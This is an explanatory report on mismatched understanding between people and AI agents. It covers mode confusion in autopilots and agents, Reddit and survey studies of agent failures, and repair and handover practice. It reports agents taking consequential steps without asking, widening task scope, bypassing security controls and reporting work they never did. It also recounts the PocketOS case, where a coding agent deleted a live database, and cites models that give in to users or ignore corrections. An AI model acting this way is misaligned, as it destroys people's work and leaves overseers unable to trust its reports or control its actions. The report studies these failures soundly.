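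The method uses Bayes' rule to estimate what each person believes:

chance of a belief, given the actions ∝ initial chance of the belief × chance of each action if the person holds it.

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The computer multiplies the chances of all the actions so far. Suppose the two items are equally likely at first. A circulating nurse who thinks the request was for a scalpel moves towards the storage area on 80 percent of steps, and one who thinks it was for sutures does so on 30 percent. After one step in that direction, the chance that the nurse thinks the request was for a scalpel is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73 percent. After two steps it is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09), or 88 percent. The computer does the same calculation for the scrub nurse and reports a mismatch if the two nurses' most likely beliefs differ.

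In simulations of this task, the method detected 75.9 percent of mismatches from seven steps, five of which came after the request. It detected 98.5 percent from the full sequence of about 30 steps, but by then the wrong item might already have arrived.

The other simulation involved protamine, a drug that restores normal clotting after heart surgery. The junior anaesthetist should give it gradually, because a single large dose can cause a dangerous reaction. In 155 of 300 simulated operations, the anaesthetist wrongly believed that the plan was to give it all at once. The method identified 119 of these cases (77 percent) when the surgeon asked for the drug, before the anaesthetist could make the mistake.

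But its overall accuracy was only 66.3 percent, which implies about 65 false alarms in the 145 operations without a mismatch. Seo and colleagues consider false alarms less important when a missed error could kill someone. However, a manager who got false warnings on nearly half of the operations without a mismatch would probably start to ignore the warnings.

These results are also close to a best case. The researchers gave the computer each person's probability of taking each action under each belief, and they used those same probabilities to generate the simulated actions. The method also assumes that the computer can observe every action, that beliefs don't change during the task, and that the true belief is on a list prepared in advance. If the circulating nurse thought the request was for gauze, the computer would still have to choose between sutures and a scalpel.

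An AI agent would meet some of these conditions better than a nurse. Software can log all its actions, and researchers could estimate how likely each action is by running many copies of the agent with different information. Daniel would be harder to model, because if he closes the donor file, he may think his part is finished or he may have gone to lunch.

### What is practical during real work

Rating concepts and coding whole conversations take too long for most jobs and are more useful for comparing teams or designs. Inferring beliefs from actions is practical only for narrow tasks that recur often enough for someone to learn how people usually behave.

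Pausing is much easier in office work than in an aircraft. The manager can hold the donor job for two minutes, ideally just before a step that is hard to undo. She doesn't need to choose a random moment as a researcher would. She and the agent could each answer a few questions, such as which rows will disappear, whether anyone has changed the file since the agent read it, and what will happen once she approves. She should write down her answers before seeing the agent's, because otherwise she may adopt them. They should then check the factual answers against the file, even where her answers match the agent's.

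Andrews and colleagues warn that questions can change a person's mental model by drawing attention to something they hadn't considered. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to measure the model as it was, but it is useful to the manager because a question about recent changes may remind her to mention Daniel's new column.

A short prediction test is worth doing when an agent is new or its developer has updated it. The manager could choose five difficult pairs of donors, predict what the agent will do with each, and then run the agent on a copy of the list. Users' reports of past failures can help her choose the pairs.

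Software can continuously check for some omissions without estimating anyone's beliefs. For example, if the donor file has changed since the agent last read it, the agent's copy is out of date. Comparing the time of the last change with the time of the last read takes less computation and is more reliable than using a language model to infer from the messages what information the agent has.

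## How a mismatch shows in joint work

People can't compare their understanding with the agent's before every step, so they often learn of a mismatch only when the agent does something they didn't expect. Aviation researchers call this an automation surprise, where an automated system behaves differently from what its operator's mental model predicts. Many such surprises involve modes, which are settings that change how a system responds to the same input. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, gives the example of a flight management system with separate modes for cruise, initial descent and landing. Mode confusion occurs when the system isn't in the mode its operator assumes.

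Nadine Sarter and David Woods put the operator's reaction in the title of a 1995 paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* Rushby, Crow and Palmer reported in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (1999) that mode confusion had become prevalent in automated cockpits and that investigators had linked it to several crashes. The crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 made much the same mistake in 1972, when they flew on without noticing that their autopilot had disengaged.

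### A climb that didn't stop

A NASA study recorded one of these surprises almost second by second. The researchers put 22 airline crews in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators for about two hours each. One crew had abandoned a landing, levelled off at 2,100 feet and received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain entered 5,000 feet, which armed altitude capture, a function that stops the climb at the chosen height. The autopilot then began to climb at about 2,000 feet per minute.

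At 4,000 feet, the captain pressed a button that set the autopilot to climb at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet that the autopilot automatically switched to a levelling-off mode, which also disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain raised the rate of climb to about 4,000 feet per minute. Earlier in the climb, this would only have changed how fast the aircraft reached 5,000 feet. Now it cancelled the levelling-off and, with altitude capture disarmed, left the climb with no altitude limit.

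As the aircraft passed its assigned altitude, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. In a real flight, it could have entered airspace assigned to another aircraft.

The captain's explanation was wrong. Altitude capture had armed when he entered the altitude, and the autopilot had disarmed it later. The only indication was a display window that changed from "ALT" to blank a tenth of a second before he turned the wheel. A surprise reveals that two models differ, but the person may still misjudge where.

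### Comparing two machines

Analysts use Rushby's method to look for such surprises before anyone flies the aircraft. They describe the autopilot as a state machine, a list of the conditions it can be in and the rules for moving between them. A second state machine describes what a pilot might plausibly believe. A program then feeds both machines every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence after which their states don't match.

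In the altitude example, the pilot's machine is the simpler one. Altitude capture is either on or off, and once on, it stays on until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot cancels it. This machine has no levelling-off mode, which is harmless as long as the pilot can still predict whether the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. Rushby therefore required the two machines to match only on that prediction. The program found a sequence of three events after which they did not match.

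| Event | Autopilot's state | Pilot's belief | Will the climb stop at the chosen altitude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot arms capture | Climbing, capture armed | Capture is on | Yes, and the pilot expects it to |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off, capture disarmed | Capture is on | Yes, and the pilot expects it to |
| Pilot selects a rate of climb | Climbing, capture disarmed | Capture is on | No, but the pilot expects it to |

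After the second event, the pilot is already wrong about a detail, but the error doesn't change what the pilot expects the aircraft to do. The mismatch starts to matter only after the third event.

The search took 0.24 seconds, but repairing the design took longer because each change revealed or created another problem. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had analysed the same case by hand and proposed that capture should stay armed until the autopilot began to hold an altitude. Rushby made that change, ran the program again and found that a pilot who set the autopilot to hold its current altitude would now disarm capture without realising. After he corrected this, another run showed that pressing the capture button again during levelling-off would not cancel capture, although the pilot would think it had. After one more change, the two machines matched in every case.

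Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about capture could flip at any moment. He added a light that showed whether capture was armed. In the repaired design, the light was enough to prevent surprises after the pilot's own actions, as long as the pilot checked it before each one. A display can't help if it lacks the information needed to predict what will happen, and Rushby reports that Degani and Heymann described an autopilot then in use that had this fault.

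The analyst using this method has to guess the operator's mental model, for example from training materials, and the comparison leaves out problems such as overloaded attention. Rushby also did not know whether his description matched the real MD-88 autopilot. The program can therefore find surprises that a design allows, but it can't predict how often they will occur. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines this kind of search with simulations to study the interaction in more detail.

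### An agent that still has approval to act

The same comparison works for an AI agent whose software gives it modes. Suppose the charity's agent proposes changes to the donor list in "suggest only" mode and makes them in "act" mode. The manager looks at the first few proposed merges and approves the work, which puts the agent in "act" mode. A little later, she asks why it merged two rows for a donor called Patel, and it explains.

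She assumes that her question has paused the work and returned the agent to making suggestions, but only the stop button ends her approval. This is the one place where the rules of the two machines differ.

| Event | Agent's mode afterwards | Mode she thinks it is in |
|---|---|---|
| She approves the work | Act | Act |
| She asks a question | Unchanged | Suggest only |
| She presses stop | Suggest only | Suggest only |

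Both machines start in "suggest only". Her approval moves both to "act", but her question then moves only her machine back to "suggest only". If she now remarks that the two Okafor rows also look alike, she expects the agent to propose a merge, but it merges them.

This example is small enough to check completely on paper. The agent can be in either of two modes and she can believe it is in either one, which makes four possible pairs, but these events can produce only three of them. Trying each of the three events from each of those pairs takes nine steps. Her belief leads her to expect the wrong behaviour only in the pair where the agent can act and she thinks it can't.

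The fourth pair, in which she thinks the agent is acting but it can only suggest, could occur if her approval expired whenever the software restarted. She would then wait for the agent while it waited for her, and there would be no list on Friday. Leveson lists mode changes that happen without any action by the operator, like this one, among the design features that tend to confuse operators.

The mismatch begins when the manager asks about the Patels but shows only when she mentions the Okafors. If she presses stop in between, it never shows. Counting surprises therefore underestimates how often the partners' models differ.

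A designer could make every question end the approval, as the user expects, but then someone who asked "Are you nearly done?" would stop the job by accident. The designer could instead show the current mode beside the box where the user types, though Rushby's example of a forgetful pilot suggests that this works only if the user looks at it before typing. It would be safer for the agent to end its answer with a sentence such as "I'm still merging rows, so press stop if you want me to wait."

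The comparison is reliable only for modes that the software enforces. If the approval is only a sentence in the conversation, the language model has to interpret whether a later question withdraws it, and its interpretation of the same question may vary. The analyst then has no fixed rules to write down and would have to run the agent many times to observe its behavior.

### What users complain about

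In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use by collecting 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect or want. A language model, GPT-5.1, found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 of the posts and sorted them into 23 categories. Two researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 95 percent of the model's labels were right, but that it had missed about a third of the failures.

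The table regroups ten of the categories by what the user and the agent appear to understand differently: the task, the agent's authority or the state of the work.

| Mismatch about | What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Departed from the agreed or expected plan | 11.5% |
| Task | Planned work that the user didn't want | 1.8% |
| Authority | Widened the scope of the task | 7.5% |
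| Authority | Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Authority | Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |
| Authority | Acted outside its role, such as by editing while in plan mode | 0.8% |
| State | Reported work it had not done | 10.3% |
| State | Described files or services wrongly | 3.2% |
| State | Described its own tools wrongly | 3.1% |
| State | Kept to a plan that events had overtaken | 0.5% |

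These ten categories make up 44 percent of the reported failures. One user approved plans and then found the agent doing something else. Another wanted only recommendations on a document, but the agent began rewriting it. A third found that one of 15 files had not changed, although the agent had reported updating it.

The document case resembles the donor list example but may not be mode confusion. The manager was wrong about the agent's mode, and a clearer display would help. A user who puts an agent in plan mode and then sees it edit a file knew the mode but mistakenly expected the agent to respect it. That user needs software that blocks edits in plan mode.

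Mittal and colleagues left out posts about plain lack of ability, such as an agent that could not solve a coding problem. Separating lack of ability from a mismatch matters because better communication can fix only the mismatch. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the failure would still have happened if both partners had known the same things. An agent that can't read a scanned donation form will fail however well the manager briefs it. But if it reports that it has entered all the forms, its lack of ability has led to a mismatch, because the manager now wrongly believes the list is complete.

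By this test, the largest category, in which the agent keeps running without making progress (15.4 percent), is mostly not a mismatch, because the user and the agent may still agree completely about the goal. Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0 percent) is harder to classify. It is a mismatch under a functional definition of a mental model, because the user thinks the agent is using the instruction when it has no effect on what the agent does. But complaints on Reddit rarely show whether the agent misread the instruction, lost it from its context or was unable to follow it.

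### Why these shares are not failure rates

Departing from a plan made up 11.5 percent of the failures that people chose to describe, which is not the rate at which agents depart from plans. To calculate that rate, researchers would need to know how many plans agents followed, and few people post about a plan that went as agreed. Most of the posts also came from communities interested in coding or in running models on their own computers.

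Trends in the shares can be misleading for the same reason. The share of reports in the group of failures that includes ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31 percent in January 2025 to 21 percent in June 2026. Agents may have become better at following instructions, as Mittal and colleagues suggest. But because the shares must add up to 100 percent, a rise in complaints about wasted time and money would also lower this group's share, even if agents ignored instructions as often as before.

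The same researchers surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents in July and August 2026. Each participant read short scenarios about five of the 23 categories and reported whether they had experienced that kind of failure. The categories' ranking by share of Reddit complaints was almost unrelated to their ranking by how many participants had experienced them, with a correlation of 0.03. For example, agents that give in to the user despite contrary evidence account for only 1.4 percent of the Reddit failures, but 15 of the 17 participants asked about this had experienced it.

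Participants' unprompted recall was no more reliable. Before seeing any scenarios, they described a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying, and their examples covered 14 of the categories. The scenarios helped people recognise many other failures. The survey also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because it recorded whether someone had ever experienced a failure, not how often, and only 14 to 17 people judged each category.

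### Serious mismatches may be the hardest to notice

Participants also rated each failure from 1 to 5 for how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate the more serious categories of failure as harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the rank correlation between the two ratings was −0.61, where 0 would mean the two orderings were unrelated and −1 would mean one was the reverse of the other.

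Taking consequential steps without asking and reporting work that was never done were both serious and hard to notice. Bypassing security controls was rated most serious, at 4.24, while needless requests for permission, which are obvious, scored only 1.93. Most of the mismatches people notice may therefore be minor, and a session with no visible problems is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

The correlation is between opinions about categories, and the researchers did not test how often people notice real failures. People may also have judged some failures to be serious because they would be hard to notice, and an unnoticed error has longer to do damage.

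Experience may explain part of the relationship too. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who had only imagined it. A category that few people had experienced could therefore be rated as both serious and hard to notice mainly because most of its raters were guessing. But people can't report a failure they never noticed, so some who thought they had not experienced one may have been mistaken.

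### The PocketOS deletion

One widely reported case combined several of these mismatches. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, stored its data with a hosting company called Railway. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, its founder, Jer Crane, was using a coding agent called Cursor, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On April 24, 2026, the agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where changes should not affect customers. It ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway storage volume that held the live database.

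The deletion took nine seconds. Rental businesses lost reservations and new customer records, and some could not find the bookings of people who had come to collect a car. Railway later recovered the data.

The agent and Crane differed about the scope of the job. Crane had given the agent a routine task, and nobody had told it to delete anything. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway concludes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. In the terms of the Reddit study, the agent widened the scope of the task and took a consequential step without asking.

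The agent also seems to have been wrong about the environment. Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in staging and in production, the version that customers use. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed that deleting a staging volume" would affect only staging, according to a passage quoted by the identity-security group IDSA. That would be a false belief, one of the four types of discrepancy that Kowalyshyn and Scheutz distinguish.

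The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what happened inside it. Live Science cautions that an AI system's apology is text generated from its training and the conversation, and may just be what the user seems to want. The agent may have believed that the volume belonged to staging, or it may have represented nothing about the environment until Crane's question raised the subject. Rerunning copies of the agent with the environment clearly labelled could help distinguish these possibilities.

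Whichever is true, correcting either mismatch would probably have prevented the loss. If the agent had known that the volume was live, it would have had a strong reason not to delete it. If it had known that it needed permission to delete anything, it would have asked Crane, who might have noticed which volume it meant. In a post on X that Aquino quotes, Crane wrote that the project had explicit safety rules, but they did not prevent the deletion.

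A third difference made the mistake harder to undo. When someone deleted a volume through Railway's website, they could cancel the deletion within 48 hours. When a program sent the same command directly, as the agent did, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Someone who had learned how deletion works on the website would have wrongly predicted what the agent's command would do, much as the captain did when he turned the same wheel after the autopilot had changed mode.

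Another Railway customer found this out before PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks whether a volume deleted on April 13 can be recovered. An employee replies that the 48-hour window applies only to deletions made on the website.

After the PocketOS case, Railway gave direct commands the same 48-hour delay. Railway changed the system to match what people expected, as Rushby did with the autopilot, so customers no longer have to learn the exception. The delay would have limited the damage regardless of what the agent believed about the volume.

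Crane also misunderstood the situation for a time, because the agent's deletion made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website. He began to rebuild records from payments, calendars and emails, but some of that work was unnecessary because Railway had other backups elsewhere.

A newer model, Claude Opus 5, also mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, according to Antipov (2026), a Russian news report from July titled *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Backups restored only part of the data. Two cases can't show how common the mistake is, but in both, having a separate test environment didn't protect the live one once the agent confused the two.

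### Signs to look for early

A mismatch can show before it causes a loss. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on conflict between people and machines, describes conflicts that arise when a machine doesn't do what a person expects, does it at the wrong time or strength, or does something unexpected instead. The first two are easier to overlook than the third, because people have to remember what they expected in order to notice them.

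People and AI systems can also disagree without a mismatch in understanding. Matthews and colleagues point out that such disagreements can be reasonable, with each side having grounds for its judgement. The manager and the agent may both know that two rows list a Liz and an Elizabeth at the same address, and know that the other knows it, but still disagree about whether they are one donor. Checking the facts again won't settle that, so one of them has to give reasons or the manager has to decide. Matthews and colleagues also note that people who disagree with an automated system commonly ignore it and rely on their own judgement, which means they never find out whether the system had information they lacked.

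The signs in the table come from the cases above and from the donor list. Each can have another cause, and nobody has measured how reliably they predict a mismatch, so the checks are kept to a minute or two. Several checks use files and settings instead of the agent's own account, because an agent with a false belief will repeat it when asked.

| Early sign | Likely mismatch | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
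| The agent starts on a step that isn't in the plan | Task: it has changed the method or the goal | Ask which part of the request needs this step |
| It opens or edits files that nobody mentioned | Authority: it thinks the job is wider than the person does | Compare the list of changed files with the request |
| It answers a question and then changes something | Authority: its approval to act is still in force | Look at the mode setting before sending another message |
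| It does nothing when the person expects progress | Authority or state: it may be waiting for approval | Look at the time and content of its last action |
| It reports that it has finished sooner than expected | Task or state: it has a different idea of "finished", or has not done the work | Open one result and count the rows or files |
| It says that it lacks a file or tool it should have | State: its picture of its own access is wrong or out of date | Check its settings, then ask it to try |
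| It meets an error and proposes to delete or reset something | Authority and state: it may be wrong about what it may delete and what else will be lost | Confirm the exact item, what depends on it and whether anyone can undo the deletion |
| A test item and a live item have the same name | State: either partner may mean the wrong one | Compare their unique identifiers and confirm the environment |
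| The person refers to a file that the agent has moved or replaced | State: the person's picture is out of date | The agent says what it changed, and when, before it continues |

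## Repairing misunderstandings and handing work over

Once the manager notices a mismatch, she has to correct it and find out whether the correction worked. Suppose she tells the agent to take out the donors who have moved. It replies that it has removed 31 donors whose address changed this year. She meant people the charity can no longer reach, so she writes, "No, keep anyone whose new address we have. Only remove people whose last letter came back." The agent answers that it will restore the 31 and remove the 8 donors whose last letter came back and who have no newer address on file. To check, she opens the list and finds a donor she knows moved in March, with the new address.

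Conversation analysts call this exchange a repair. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) describes its three parts. The trouble source is whatever caused the difficulty, here the word "moved". The initiation signals the problem, and the completion resolves it. The manager could start this repair only because the agent had told her which donors it removed. If it had replied "Done", she might have learned of the mistake when a donor asked why no letter had come.

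### Why "understood" is weak proof

If the agent interprets 8 of every 10 corrections properly but replies "Understood" to all 10, the manager can't tell from the reply which ones it misunderstood. If it instead restates each correction, the restatement will match what she meant in the 8 cases it got right, and perhaps in 1 of the other 2, where it repeats her words but would apply them differently. The agent would then be right in 8 of the 9 cases where its restatement matches.

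A restatement that includes a consequence, such as the number of donors, is better evidence of understanding, because a wrong reading would usually give a different number. The agent's next action is better still, provided the two readings lead to different actions. The donor who moved in March is a good test, since the agent would remove her under its first reading and keep her under the manager's.

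An agent may restate a correction accurately and still break it later. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, collected rules from users' corrections to coding agents, such as an instruction to clean up temporary files. They gave six models 19 new tasks to which 29 of these rules applied. The agents followed 32 percent of the applicable rules when nobody told them what the rules were, 55 percent when all the rules were in their context, and 54 percent when only the relevant ones were. When software also checked the agents' work against each rule, the figure rose to 70 percent. In some of the remaining failures, the agent had acknowledged the correction or repeated it in its plan before breaking it.

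In a second test, simulated users corrected agents during some tasks, and the researchers counted violations in later ones. On one benchmark, three models with no memory of the corrections violated 99 to 100 percent of the applicable preferences. With rules and checks, they violated 35 to 69 percent, and their task scores hardly changed. If the manager's correction matters for every mailing, she should have software check each new list for missing donors with a current address. She should also say that the rule is permanent, because the agent can't tell from her message whether it applies only to this Friday.

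A correction is more informative when it identifies which part of the AI's understanding needs to change. *Alignment Games* (2026) discusses a request for a poster that is "visually appealing for a five-year-old". If the result is wrong, the person can explain that it has too much text, that "playful" doesn't mean busy, and that readability matters more than novelty. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, includes a less informative correction. A user asked for a change to a README file, the agent started running installation commands, and the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. Repeating the request may be enough if the agent had lost track of it, but it gives no new information to an agent that misread it.

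### How language models handle misunderstandings

People start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes in conversation with each other, according to research cited in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026). Early chat models did much less to prevent or resolve misunderstandings. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write what the teacher, supporter or persuader would say next in conversations between people. The model's messages were 77.5 percent less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In emotional support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 28 percent of messages, while GPT-3.5 did so in 11 percent and never asked for clarification.

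The researchers partly blame preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers. Their results for one Mistral model are less clear. In the same emotional-support conversations, the version with this training asked somewhat fewer follow-up questions than the version without it, but more often acknowledged what people said.

In a later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared logs from two AI chat services with conversations in which a person played the assistant. The table shows each kind of message as a share of that speaker's messages.

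| Kind of message | With an AI assistant | With a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User clarifies something | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies something | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

The researchers conclude that language models are three times less likely than people to clarify. But this figure compares the AI assistants with their own users, and the human assistants clarified just as rarely as the AI ones. The two settings differed more in how much users had to correct afterwards, though the tasks also differed, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, the number of questions an assistant asks seems a poor measure of how well it avoids misunderstandings.

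Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In one of the AI services, 12 percent of users' opening messages signalled a misunderstanding, for instance by rephrasing an earlier request. After such a message, the next one had a 30 percent chance of signalling a misunderstanding too. This may have been because the first repair failed or because the request was difficult.

These models seldom asked even when they clearly needed to. Shaikh and Mozannar's group selected requests that had probably led to trouble or further questions, and the models they tested took the initiative on only 2 percent of them. But when a separate program predicted trouble and told a small Llama model to ask, its overall score on the benchmark rose to 54 percent, twice that of the best unaided model. That suggests the models could ask suitable questions but usually didn't. (When asking is worth the person's time is a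 separate matter.)

More recently, Lachenmaier and colleagues tested how models respond when a user objects. They gave five models thousands of maths problems and challenged every answer in three ways. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether that particular answer was correct, or suggested the answer 36, which was always wrong. The table shows the results for three of the models on problems that had a solution.

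| Model | Right answers it kept | Wrong answers it corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70-billion-parameter distilled version) | 57–69% | 62–70% |

The DeepSeek model corrected most of its mistakes but also abandoned many right answers. GPT-4o rarely changed its answers, right or wrong. Claude seemed the best of the three on these problems, but it was easier to mislead on problems with no solution. When Claude had wrongly given a number for one of these and the user only questioned it, Claude withdrew the number 34 to 46 percent of the time. When the user suggested 36 as the answer, Claude did so only 13 percent of the time and often gave a new wrong answer instead.

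All three models now have successors, and the user's intentions can't change the answer to a maths problem the way they can change the right result in an office job. But the results show why a changed answer doesn't prove understanding. If the manager asks, "Shouldn't it be 8 donors?", the agent may say 8 because she did, so she should ask it to list the donors.

Partners also need to remember what worked. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs take turns describing abstract figures so their partner could pick the right one from a grid. Each of the ten figures came up five times. The AI was GPT-5 with low reasoning effort.

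| Pair | Right choices, first time | Right choices, fifth time | Length of descriptions, first and fifth time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 and 6 words |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 and 56 words |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 words by the fifth time |

The mixed pairs, in which a person worked with GPT-5, improved about as steadily as the pairs of people, but they started much lower and still chose wrongly about 30 percent of the time at the end. People tended to use comparisons such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 mostly described shapes and angles. People also stayed closer to their previous wording for a figure when it had worked. GPT-5 did this with another copy of itself but not significantly with a person. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use short comparisons as people do. Its messages became as short as people's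 and accuracy rose slightly, but the mixed pairs still did clearly worse than the pairs of people. An agent that talks like a person may therefore still understand a phrase differently.

Some models also dismiss evidence that something is wrong. *PARLEY* (2026) tests pairs of language models on puzzles where each model has different information. In one case, a checking tool reported one remaining difference between two grids, but both agents declared that the grids matched and blamed the tool. In another, an agent submitted "pink flip-flop" as the missing item, learned that this was wrong, and submitted it again.

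### A puzzle with and without a shared view

A repair is easier to start when one partner can see what the other has done. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with 40 adults in the UK who each solved puzzles with GPT-4.1 by text chat. The helper could see a target pattern of four pieces. The worker had 24 pieces, many of them similar, and had to recreate the pattern from the helper's instructions. Half the participants were helpers and half were workers. In half of each group, the helper also received a picture of the worker's board with every message from the worker.

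After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same pieces in different arrangements. The researchers recorded whether the final pattern was exactly right, how many words the partners used and how they referred to the pieces. Another model, GPT-5.2, labelled each message as an instruction, a request for clarification, a repair or an acceptance.

Pairs with a shared view produced significantly more exact patterns. Accuracy did not improve significantly over the four puzzles in either condition, although the pieces stayed the same. However, human helpers who could see the board used fewer words as they went on, so they became quicker.

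In earlier studies, pairs of people who lost the shared view talked more to make up for it, but the pairs with GPT-4.1 did not. Without a shared view, they made more mistakes but used about as many words as the pairs that had one, and significantly fewer clarifications and repairs when the human was the helper. Most of their messages accepted what the other had said.

Two exchanges in the chat logs may explain why. One participant placed a piece and asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 answered that it couldn't see the board and gave the next instruction. That was honest, but it could have asked the participant to describe the board. Another participant had to tell GPT-4.1 to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, and had to repeat this when the same piece came up in the next puzzle. This case is less clear because the arrangement had changed and the rotation might not have applied any more, but a careful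 partner would have asked whether it did.

People adapted to the AI more than it adapted to them. GPT-4.1 used identifiers such as "ID 10" for the pieces because its software required them, and some participants started using them too, even though they were harder to remember than names such as "the spiral". GPT-4.1 also kept using long descriptions when participants had switched to short ones.

The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, so it could have missed moderate effects. It also had no pairs of people doing the same task by text, so some of the contrast with earlier research may come from typing instead of speaking. The researchers stress that the results apply to GPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced. The advantage of a shared view is the most reliable finding, because it agrees with decades of work on human pairs. The manager will therefore probably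 catch more mistakes by watching rows change in the list than by asking the agent how it is getting on.

### Who starts the repair

Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which Corti and Gillespie found that people were more likely to repair misunderstandings with an agent that appeared human. In the chat logs, however, users corrected AI assistants six times as often as human ones. The two findings may be compatible, because the logs count corrections but not misunderstandings. If AI assistants caused many more misunderstandings, users could correct a smaller share of them and still make more corrections overall.

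People may also give up. Poelitz and colleagues suggest that their participants asked fewer questions over time because GPT-4.1 didn't build on the answers. If so, an experienced user's silence could mean either that the agent now understands or that the user has stopped trying.

Agents seldom start the repair themselves, although the best-known figure exaggerates how seldom. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents and found 16,118 misunderstandings or other breakdowns. Only 9 percent had a resolution visible in the logs. Of these, the agent fixed 91 percent after the developer objected and 3 percent on its own, and the developer took over in the rest. But the study counted a breakdown only if the developer objected or made a correction at some point, so it missed most cases in which an agent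 noticed its own mistake before anyone complained.

In 23 percent of the breakdowns, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying that a feature worked when it didn't. This share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even as breakdowns became less frequent overall. An agent's statement that it has fixed a problem is therefore poor evidence that the repair is complete. Breakdowns were also more likely after a session that had one (52 percent, compared with 34 percent otherwise). Some projects may be harder than others, but an agent that starts afresh each session can also repeat a mistake the developer has already corrected.

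### When the work runs for weeks

In longer projects, understanding can be lost even when nobody makes a mistake. Lindley and colleagues describe this in three groups. The first was a small scientific team working with biological data, which they interviewed and observed between March and June 2026. Before an analysis, an agent asked the team what they wanted, one question at a time. The members often gathered around one screen to discuss their answers, and discovered that three of them had three different answers to the same question. They left these sessions with a clearer shared understanding.

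However, much of the discussion never reached the agent, because only the final answers went into the prompt or specification. The team's reasoning was also lost when members passed work on. A colleague who received an agent's code could see what the code did but often not why the team had chosen that analysis, and had to work this out before continuing.

The second group, seven members of a machine-learning research team, relied on meetings. They set objectives each quarter, planned work two weeks at a time and met weekly in smaller groups. Between meetings, members who thought they shared an objective came to differ about priorities or what would count as success, and often noticed only at the next meeting. They reported that agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

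The third group was the researchers themselves, whose shared goal files stayed the same while their thinking changed. They had rules for marking what an agent had written, but no reliable way to notice when a goal was out of date. What individuals worked out in their own sessions with agents also stayed outside the shared store.

Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which people and agents build enough common understanding to start, act on it until their understandings drift apart as the work changes, and then rebuild it before continuing. Drift isn't always harmful, because specialists can usefully see a problem differently. It needs attention when the differences would lead to incompatible actions.

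The researchers therefore recommend rebuilding at "consequential moments", when someone is about to act on a document that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. For the charity, one such moment comes just before the list goes to the printer. They also suggest showing the status of a goal or plan, such as "current" or "superseded". If the mailing moves from Friday to Monday, someone should mark the old schedule as superseded so that an agent doesn't treat both dates as valid.

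Nobody has tested this framework. The three cases helped produce it, so they can't confirm it. One of them also describes the researchers' own work. The cycle is general enough to fit almost any long project. A useful test would compare teams that rebuild before risky steps with teams that rely on regular meetings, and count how much work each has to redo.

### A handover procedure

A handover needs the same rebuilding, but the person or agent who did the work may not be there to answer questions. If the agent has to stop at noon on Thursday and Daniel will finish the list, the agent's note should cover six things.

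| Part | What it should answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | What is finished, and where is it? | "The cleaned list is in a new file. I removed 46 identical rows and left 12 similar pairs alone." |
| Reasons | Why was it done this way, and what was ruled out? | "I didn't match on address alone, because relatives often share one." |
| Open questions | What still needs a decision, and whose? | "Should people who gave both online and by post get one letter? I asked the manager on Wednesday and have no answer." |
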